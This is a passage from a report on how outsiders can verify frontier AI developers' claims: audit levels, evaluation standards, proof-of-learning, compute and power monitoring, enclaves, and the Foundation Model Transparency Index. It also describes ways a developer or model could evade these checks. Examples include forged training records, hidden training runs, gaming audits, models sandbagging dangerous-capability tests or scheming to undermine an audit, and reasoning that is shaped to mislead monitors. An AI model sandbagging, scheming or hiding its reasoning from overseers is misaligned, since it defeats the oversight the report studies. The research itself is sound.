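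At AAL-1, the evidence would be a signed statement from management, a description of how the training software passes answers to the graders, and an interview with whoever is responsible. The auditors could also read the reasoning of several versions of the model saved during training. They would have grounds for suspicion if it became less and less candid, but would learn little if it stayed candid, because OpenAI's models wrote openly about misbehaving even though some of their graders had seen the reasoning. Anthropic could have signed the statement in good faith when it was false. The auditors could conclude only that they found nothing to contradict the company.

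At AAL-2, auditors get samples of the training logs, so they could read exactly what the graders received in randomly chosen episodes, along with the code that assembled it. If they examined 300 episodes and found no chain of thought in what the graders received, they could be 95 per cent confident that the fault affected fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. A program could check many more episodes and lower that limit much further. The auditors should draw the sample themselves from a complete list of episodes, though the AAL-2 description does not include this requirement. They should also ask engineers whether they know that graders are not supposed to see the reasoning.

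An AAL-2 audit done this way would almost certainly have caught Anthropic's 8 per cent error. It would not catch falsified logs or a training run missing from the list. The check needs AAL-2 access but far less time and money than a full AAL-2 audit, because a small team could do it in days once the logs were available. Combining access, duration and breadth into one grade works for assessing a whole company but is clumsy for checking a single claim.

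At AAL-3, software would inspect the graders' inputs in every episode during training and alert the auditors when anyone changed the code that computes rewards. The auditors would check whether the company's disclosed runs account for all the work done by its chips, since a large unexplained remainder would suggest a hidden run. They could also read staff messages about the graders and trace the older models whose transcripts went into the training data. They might then conclude that no grader had received the chain of thought in any run above an agreed size, provided nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

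This access would also let them examine a subtler problem. Apollo Research, which wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, would have them examine how a developer responds to warning signs. A developer that notices alarming reasoning in a half-trained model might add examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. Each correction could be sensible, but MINT Research quotes Apollo as saying that enough of them are "hard to distinguish from training directly against the CoT" (chain of thought). The company's claim would then be true as the two sides had defined it, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on the model's reasoning.

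AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company might be lying. They would want records of which code ran, signed by the chips that ran it, logs that nobody could alter without being detected, and matching conclusions from teams that had worked separately. They would visit data centres unannounced and offer rewards to employees who reported a hidden run. Producing this kind of technical proof for a frontier model is still a research problem. The proof would establish only which code had run on which data, and somebody would still have to read the code to see whether it showed the model's reasoning to a grader.

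### The conditions that AEF-1 sets

A developer can undermine an audit at any level through the contract, for example by allowing too little time, insisting on its own methods or keeping the right to block publication. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation.

Developers must at least let evaluators put any question to the model, and ideally let them examine its internals. They must also provide enough computing power for exploratory tests and enough time for thorough ones. Evaluators must keep control of the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the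 developer, and must not accept a fee that varies with the result. Readers should be able to learn who did the work, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication.

Brundage and colleagues adopt many of these conditions for audits. But AEF-1 is a standard for individual evaluations, and an evaluator could meet its minimum for access without seeing a training record. An evaluation that satisfies AEF-1 may therefore reach only AAL-1 or fall short of it.

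Adan and colleagues point out another gap in AEF-1, which can show that an evaluator had adequate access on one occasion but not whether the evaluator could repeat the work without the goodwill of whoever controls the models and computers. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, yet there is no record that it ran any of the models. It influenced what was tested but apparently had no control over the models or computers. Auditors of a frontier developer could be in a similar position if the company's staff ran every query for them.

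### Certificates and compliance reviews

Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The certificate covers an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes that it uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier checks that the system meets the standard and that staff use it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

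The standard does not specify how safe a model must be, and a certificate does not confirm a company's claims about any particular model. A certifier might ask whether a developer has a procedure for approving changes to its training software, who runs it, and whether its use is recorded. A frontier auditor would ask the same questions and then read what the graders had received. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and its graders saw the reasoning of several models that it released afterwards. The certifier's job did not include searching for such faults, so a customer would have been wrong to treat the certificate as evidence about training.

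Good management still matters, since clear responsibilities are a sensible remedy for the confusion that Redwood Research suspected among Anthropic's staff. ISO/IEC 42001 also has the advantage that firms already certify companies against it, whereas the criteria for a frontier audit are largely unwritten.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. Such a review falls between a certificate and a full audit. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks.

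If a framework requires a company to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before each release, a compliance reviewer checks whether the company ran the test and acted on the result. An adequacy reviewer judges whether the test is any good and whether the company has set the danger threshold in the right place. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both kinds of review, and also to examine claims the company makes outside the framework.

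The narrower review is easier to start because the company has already written the criteria. It is also easier to pass, since a company can weaken its framework. It could also miss the chain-of-thought errors, because Anthropic made its claim about training in a system card, and a reviewer who checked only whether the company followed its safety framework might have had no reason to check that claim.

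Homewood and colleagues also consider how a finding of noncompliance could affect decisions about development and release. Brundage and colleagues say less about this. Their auditors make recommendations, and the consequences depend on the board, regulators, customers and insurers. Charnock and colleagues say the developer should name a senior employee who must respond to the findings. They would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and the most serious to the government if nothing else works.

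### Box-ticking, gaming and stale findings

Auditors who follow a fixed checklist may complete it and still miss the danger. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that financial auditing still suffers from it despite decades of reform. They propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while its methods change as AI does, with room for unscripted attacks on the system. They recognize that this flexibility creates another problem, because the more auditors can use their judgement, the more a company gains by shopping around for lenient ones.

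Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had falsified its accounts. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, to check whether the first result depended on who did the work. The proposal is reasonable, but no such body exists, and creating one would probably require legislation. Until then, they count on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, few of whom can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

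Gaming is harder to prevent. When a measure becomes a target, people raise their score on it and neglect what it was meant to measure (Goodhart's law). One proposal for tests of models is that auditors keep their questions private and plant distinctive text among them, so that they can later tell whether a company has trained on them. These defences should work fairly well for tests, but they do little to stop developers from gaming a review of their training records. If developers know that auditors will look for reasoning in the graders' inputs, they can keep it out of those inputs and make the reasoning look better by other means, as in Apollo's example. Auditors can respond only by changing what they look for, which is another reason to let them choose their own methods.

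A model may also game the audit by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. AAL-2 includes investigating this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from scheming well enough to undermine an audit. Those months have passed, so auditors can no longer assume that models are incapable of it.

Findings also go out of date. An audit may take months, and a developer can release several new versions in that time. Brundage and colleagues propose expiry conditions and continuous monitoring, but nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model should invalidate a finding. Extensive monitoring begins only at AAL-3, and they recommend AAL-1 and AAL-2 for now. At AAL-1 in particular, the public would depend on the company to report that its own favorable result had expired.

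Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. With employees' access, these evaluators could notice many changes without special hardware or cryptography. But they would also get to know the staff whose work they were judging, and Brundage and colleagues list familiarity among the things that bias auditors.

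## Checking a training run without relying on the developer's word

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders, and an auditor with honest records could have found the larger errors. Auditing is harder if the developer wants to mislead the auditors, because the developer chooses which records they see. If it hands over complete logs of nine training runs and omits a tenth run, every check on the nine will pass. To notice the missing run, the auditors need evidence the developer did not prepare.

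Large companies sometimes deceive inspectors. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not reflect normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

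*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a verifier has to confirm both that the declared training produced the declared model and that nobody used a large number of chips for something undeclared. Much of this research is designed for treaties between rival states, so it assumes a more determined cheat than most company auditors will meet.

### Recomputing part of a run

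Training is a long series of small steps. At each one, a program takes the current weights, a batch of data and some settings, and computes slightly different weights. Anyone with the same inputs can repeat the step. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) uses this to let a developer prove that it trained a model. The method was meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to check outsourced training.

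The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, as most already do, and records the settings and the data used at each step. It also commits to the record by publishing a signature, so that it cannot quietly rewrite the history later. The verifier loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the next *k* steps, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The stretch passes if

*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*,

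where *W*′ is the verifier's result, *W* is the developer's checkpoint, *d* is a measure of the distance between them, and *δ* is a tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because chips introduce tiny random differences, even when running the same program on the same data. In a test on a small image classifier, repeating one step gave almost exactly the original weights, but repeating the entire run gave weights about 96 per cent as far from the original as those of a separately trained model. The verifier therefore has to check the run in short stretches. To save computing power, Jia and colleagues recomputed only the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a forged record to contain sudden jumps.

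Both the tolerance and the focus on large changes were weaknesses. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which all seven of the original researchers helped to write, showed how to forge records with a small fraction of the computation that training takes. One kind of forgery used steps so small that any discrepancy fell within the tolerance. Another combined a few large, genuine changes, which the verifier would check, with invented ones. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step defeated every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

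A verifier can avoid the second trick by picking stretches at random after the developer has committed to its record. This works well if most of the record is false. But if the developer has altered only 5 stretches out of 1,000, a verifier who recomputes 20 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of picking an altered one.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), a more recent project from the company Gensyn, removes the need for a tolerance. It forces the operations that normally vary to happen in a fixed order, so that different kinds of ordinary hardware produce exactly the same bits. No single machine could repeat the whole run, but many auditors can divide up the steps and together certify all of them. Gensyn published the model, its pretraining data and every checkpoint, which no frontier developer is likely to do. Exact replay can also require a lot of storage. *OVIG* (2026), which checks outsourced fine-tuning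 approximately, calculates that an exact alternative would need more than 1,100 times as much.

### Testing whether the declared data made the model

Proof-of-learning was designed to stop a forger who wanted to avoid the cost of training. A developer being audited, however, has trained the model, has plenty of chips, and may want to misreport the data it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tries to address this case and calls a solution to it a "proof of training data".

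The method starts before training, when the developer runs every item in the dataset through a hash function. The function turns each item into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. The developer then combines the codes into one number, which determines both the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data. Swapping one document for another would change both, so a developer has no practical way to train on one dataset and later find a more respectable one that fits the same checkpoints.

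The verifier then tests whether the model remembers the data at the right time. Language models predict a passage unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forget it. For a passage *d* and weights *W*, the memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on the passage, the score is 0.2. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the passage's turn in the order. If the declared passages show no such jump, the model probably did not train on them when the developer claims it did. A sample of 1 per cent of the data was enough in the experiments, and the new tests cost about 1.3 per cent as much computing power as the training itself.

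These tests exposed records stitched together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped some of the declared data. Extra data is much harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test for passages it has never seen. When the researchers added undeclared computer code equal to 5 per cent of the data in one stretch of training, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount during that stretch, and retraining it confirmed the cheating. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method cannot yet spot an inserted backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger.

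The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during the run and nobody can fix the order beforehand. This is a serious gap because graders saw the models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. An auditor could in principle still recompute steps from saved attempts and scores, but would lose the protection against substituted data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands that the trainer replay part of the run. The method can determine whether a particular item was present in the training data or absent from it. Proof of absence would be valuable to auditors because many safety promises are about what a developer left out, such as dangerous biology papers or transcripts from older models.

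### Accounting for the chips

Auditors cannot detect an undeclared run by checking the declared ones, however thoroughly they do it. But a large run needs thousands of chips, which are expensive, bulky and countable. A verifier can check that the declared work adds up to the amount the chips should have done, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and an audit covers 90 days. As for a single run, the total number of operations is chips × time × peak speed × utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice). At peak speed, these chips would have performed 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer declares 2.8 × 10²⁶ for all its training, experiments and service to customers. The number of operations left to explain depends on the utilisation.

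| Utilisation | Operations performed | Operations declared | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | none |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |

Each percentage point of utilisation represents 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times what Google used to train its PaLM model in 2022. If the true figure is 45 per cent and the developer reports 36, it has hidden more computation than the whole 6 × 10²⁵ run in the earlier example. It could do this while reporting its chips truthfully, by claiming that its software was somewhat inefficient. Auditors could narrow the range of plausible figures by running a piece of the declared work themselves and timing it. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job as an open problem.

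*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed inspecting chips, which avoids this arithmetic. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the model weights in its memory and keep a hash of them. For every hash, the developer would have to produce a record of training that results in those weights. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for hashes without a matching record and for signs of tampering.

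Few inspections would be enough to find evidence of a secret run. Suppose the same developer used about 10²⁵ operations for such a run within 30 days. Even with the chips working at full speed, the run would need at least 3.8 per cent of them. If each chip saved a copy every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run would hold at least one, so about 3.6 per cent of all the developer's chips would contain evidence. A random sample of 63 chips would then have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of these, because 1 − (1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 0.9.

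The preparation is difficult because chips would need the logging software, and governments would have to track chip sales so that a developer could not hide some of its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away. Shavit also points out that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

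### Reading the electricity meter

A power meter on the supply cable is closer to what the West Virginia researchers did, because it measures from outside the machine that the developer controls. But it is a poor guide to the amount of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work would be consistent with a perfectly accurate meter reading. The energy an operation uses depends partly on the numbers involved and their format, so a developer can run its declared work in an energy-efficient way and use the energy it saves for something else.

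On Nvidia's A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work can use a less precise format that runs twice as fast. If declared work takes up 42 per cent of the machine's time, the remaining 58 per cent could fit hidden work equal to 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times capacity. Nobody has shown that a real cheat could reach this upper limit, but a schedule designed for cheating hid at least 0.41 times capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times capacity. If that fraction held for the 100,000 chips in the example, about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations could still go unnoticed.

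Meters are better at identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power supply and fitted a statistical model to the current drawn while the chip was idle or answering queries. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording "normal" work, the monitor could classify later training as normal too.

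The evidence for an entire data centre comes from simulations. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives their power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that the best way to hide this rhythm was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. Even then, a day of monitoring detected at least 87 per cent of runs. In small experiments, varying the work this way also made a model need 93 to 267 per cent more computation to learn as much.

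Such a meter would be useful in a building that the developer says is used only to serve customers. But frontier developers also train models openly in other buildings, where the rhythm alone would not distinguish a declared run from a secret one. Recording the traffic between chips might distinguish them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only an outline of a device for this purpose, and it does not address undeclared chips.

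Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to be able to evade both chip-based and external monitoring until there is much more research. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. An auditor who suspects a hidden run today would probably do best to start with chip invoices and the people who installed the chips.

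### Examining secrets inside an enclave

Most of these checks require the developer to expose its data, weights or code. Secure enclaves are meant to make this less risky. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read them. The developer and the auditor first agree on a program, for example one that puts the auditor's questions to the model and reports only the scores. In a step called attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. If the hashes match, the developer releases the key to its model, the auditor releases the key to the questions, and the program runs.

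In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, which makes privacy software, describes an early pilot it ran with staff of Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used a set of biology questions and an open-source model that stood in for Anthropic's own. Google DeepMind's trial with AVERI went further by using a proprietary model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial's unpublished questions came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations.

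An enclave could in principle hold a training record instead of a finished model. The agreed program would recompute random parts of the run and report only whether the results matched the record. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using an isolated group of computers that both sides trust.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a design for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, acknowledges that attestation moves trust from the developer to the hardware maker. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to defeat its protections, and developers often have such access to the chips they use. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the hardware as well. Attestation also covers only the machines that take part, so it cannot rule out that the developer trained something else on other chips.

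### The distance to a frontier model

No frontier developer appears to have opened a full-scale training run to any of these checks. Jia and colleagues worked with image classifiers trained on 50,000 tiny pictures. Choi and colleagues' main experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 8.8 billion tokens of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training that model took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one nine-millionth of a run of 6 × 10²⁵. Choi and colleagues also tested public models with up to 1 billion parameters, and Liu and Sharma went up to 2 billion.

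The method may also work on larger models, because the memorisation effect became clearer as models grew. The computation required need not rule it out either, if the verifier recomputes only 1 per cent of the run. For a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that would still take nearly twice as many operations as training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. The verifier would also need hardware that can reproduce the developer's calculations, which may be difficult if the developer uses its own specialised chips.

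Reinforcement learning looks like the bigger obstacle. Developers now rely on it heavily, and none of the experiments described here has verified a reinforcement learning run of any size. As a credible next step, a developer could let auditors replay randomly chosen steps from one medium-sized run, including the graders' scores. This would test whether replay works on the kind of training that went wrong in 2026, though it would not rule out a hidden run.

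### Proving what ran and judging whether it was wise

An exact replay of a training run repeats the developer's mistakes, so even a perfect record would leave the auditor with decisions to make. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a verifier could prove a model used fewer operations than a rule permits without showing that the limit keeps anyone safe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that knowing whether a developer used reinforcement learning may not be very useful, because researchers do not yet have a good understanding of how training methods affect safety.

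Verified facts can still shorten safety arguments. OpenAI would not reveal the size of the training run in which a grader saw GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning, so Redwood Research had to guess it. An agreed program running in an enclave could have confirmed that the run was below some limit without revealing its exact size. Redwood would then have had an upper bound on the pressure the grader put on the model's reasoning. It would still have needed experiments to find out how much pressure makes a model stop mentioning things its developer would want to know.

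## Scoring what developers disclose

Unlike the audits and technical checks described so far, a scorecard can do without a developer's cooperation. The leading scorecard of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model, though the index also covers an image generator.)

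### How a company earns its points

The index has 100 indicators. Each consists of a question, a note on what an answer must contain, and an invented answer that would earn the point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the current set into three groups: 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover what happens after release. An answer earns one point or nothing, and a company's score is the sum of its points. A list of recent changes to the model, which every company publishes, therefore earns as much as a figure for training compute.

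In 2023 the researchers searched for the evidence themselves. For the next two editions they asked each company to submit a report answering every question, and then published the final reports. A company could therefore earn points with information it had never made public. It could also decline to answer, and on some questions it could still earn the point by giving a good reason. For example, a developer could earn the point by saying that its contracts forbid it to reveal what it pays for licensed data.

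Seven companies submitted reports in 2025. The researchers used public documents to write reports for six others, which they considered too important to leave out. An AI agent helped with the search. It found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, most of them about the use of models. It also missed information that the researchers had found for an average of 8. The 2023 search, done without an agent, probably missed information too, so some of that year's scores may have been too low.

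Two researchers mark every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft marks and could contest them or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Neither the marking nor the companies' review involves checking whether the answers are true.

Stanford's research centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM now holds the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues state that these ties did not affect the results. Readers can judge this for themselves because the published reports give a score and a reason for every answer.

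### Answers on compute and data

One question is whether the developer discloses the amount of compute used in the model's final training run. To earn the point, the developer must give a number to at least one significant figure, explain how it calculated that number, and cover every stage of training. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point by multiplying a measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip-hour by 832,102 chip-hours to get 5.66 × 10²³ operations. Google scored zero because it endorsed an industry method for counting operations but would not give a number, saying competitors could combine the number with other details to work out its approach.

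Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, also earned the point. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company estimated that the final training run took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. It earned a second point for giving the total number of operations including experiments, about 3 × 10²⁵, and a third for giving the model's cost, which it put at $7–8 million: $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development.

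These figures are hard to reconcile. Wan and colleagues take the $6 million to be the cost of the final run. If that is right, the experiments used 24 times as many operations as the final run but cost only a quarter as much. The cost figure may leave out most of the experiments, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The index gives the same three points in either case.

To earn the point for licensed data, a developer must name its five largest sources, or all of them if it has fewer. IBM named four: OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. No other company earned the point in 2025, although newspapers have reported many licensing deals. OpenAI's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, was "Not disclosed". The marking note mentions that the Associated Press is reportedly one of OpenAI's sources, but a news report does not count as disclosure by the company.

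The scorers can be strict about wording. When asked how it acquires data, Google said that it used most of the usual methods, and it described several kinds of data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* explains that Google lost the point partly because it wrote "for example", which left open whether the list was complete. This rule is sensible, because a developer could otherwise earn the point by listing only its least controversial sources.

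IBM also earned a point for naming an outside body with direct access to its training data. The firm, Schellman, had access as part of an audit for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. The point does not depend on whether Schellman examined any of the data.

### Results of the three editions

| Edition | Developers | Source of answers | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
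| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' own search | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 57.9 | 85 (the group behind StarCoder, an open coding model) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for 7, researchers' for 6 | 40.7 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

In 2025, Writer came second with 72 and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, came third with 66. No other company reached 50, and the five large American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored between 31 and 46.

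Companies were most secretive about training data, compute, and how people use their models. On average they earned 15 per cent of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 26 per cent for compute and 25 per cent for usage data. The developers that are thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders cannot tell how much this overlap inflates the published results.

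The total score is a poor guide to how open a company is about training. Anthropic scored 46 in total but earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored only 32 but earned at least 7 of those points. Anthropic did much better on questions about policies and use. The 34 indicators, viewed separately, are a better guide to how developers build their models. Even these would not have revealed the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, because none of them covers what the graders receive.

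### Why the average fell

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers had changed most of the questions and graded a different set of companies, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that developers became less open. Nine companies appear in both editions.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
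| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

The nine companies' average fell by only 6 points. The change in membership accounts for the other 11 points of the overall fall. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Nobody had graded the newcomers before, so these scores can't show whether they had become more secretive.

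The 6-point fall combines large gains by IBM and Writer with an average loss of almost 15 points among the other seven companies. Some of that loss is due to harder questions. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Previously, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* shows that an incomplete account of how a company selected its data was enough for a point in the 2024 edition, whereas Google lost a point in 2025 for an incomplete account of how it acquired data. A few questions became easier, such as those that now cover only the five largest sources of data. Marking the 2024 answers by the 2025 standard would show how much the changes affected scores overall.

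Mistral's score is especially hard to compare. In 2024 the company submitted its own report on Mistral 7B, a model whose weights it had published. In 2025 the researchers wrote the report, which covered Medium 3, a model whose weights are secret. Reports by companies averaged 54 points that year and those by researchers 25, largely because companies can include facts that no outsider could find. But companies that submit reports also seem more open in general. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights are public, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

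The nine indicators that did not change provide the best evidence that companies stopped disclosing information they had once shared. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, then stopped naming one. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its next flagship model it gave the type of chip and the total chip-hours without the number of chips. Neither the new questions nor the new companies can explain these cases. They mostly concern newer models, so the companies left their earlier statements in place but declined to make similar ones again.

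AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta's Llama 2 report had described which kinds of behaviour the model was trained to avoid, but Wan and colleagues found no such description for Llama 4. Several important companies did become less transparent, but the decline was much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

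### What being scored changed

The index had a clear effect on disclosure in 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This information appeared in reports that the companies wrote for the index, so the cause is easier to establish than it usually is when a company changes its behaviour. The new information accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha each received. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

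The 21-point rise in the average that year is weaker evidence, because the researchers had switched from searching for the information themselves to asking developers for it. Gains among the eight developers graded in both years ranged from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs.

Several companies disclosed for the first time how many operations and chips they had used for training. Others clarified how they enforced their rules for users, or said they had used no human labour to create data. These disclosures were useful to outsiders and are evidence that companies changed what they publish, but Bommasani and colleagues do not show that any company changed how it trains models.

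The index had a smaller success in 2025, when it led some companies to disclose their security measures. Wan and colleagues note that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the index's 2025 edition, 8 of the 13 companies graded disclosed their security measures.

But most of the gains of 2024 depended on companies continuing to volunteer. Each disclosure covers one model, so a company has to decide again whether to publish when it releases the next. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said it was not an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate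 for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

Business customers may be the reason those three do well. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. IBM advertises its answers to that question. People who use a chatbot at home rarely ask about the data. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top, which fits their similar scores.

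Disclosure has also become riskier for developers. Publishers and authors are suing several of them over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A list of training data sources would help future plaintiffs. Companies also invest so much in computing power that they keep the details secret from competitors.

Wan and colleagues think the wide range of scores shows that openness is largely a choice. IBM shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly every question, but its model is small. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million on the 8-billion-parameter version, whose final training run took about a hundredth of the 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example of a frontier model. Competitors would learn much less from IBM's figures than from Google's, so IBM's score of 95 is only moderate evidence that a frontier developer could be as open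 without giving too much away to competitors.

Public promises have not made up for weak incentives to disclose. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would publish its models' capabilities and limitations. Google published the documents later. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly involve disclosing information privately rather than to the public. A developer's score might then fall even as regulators learn more about its models.

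### Careless practices that score well

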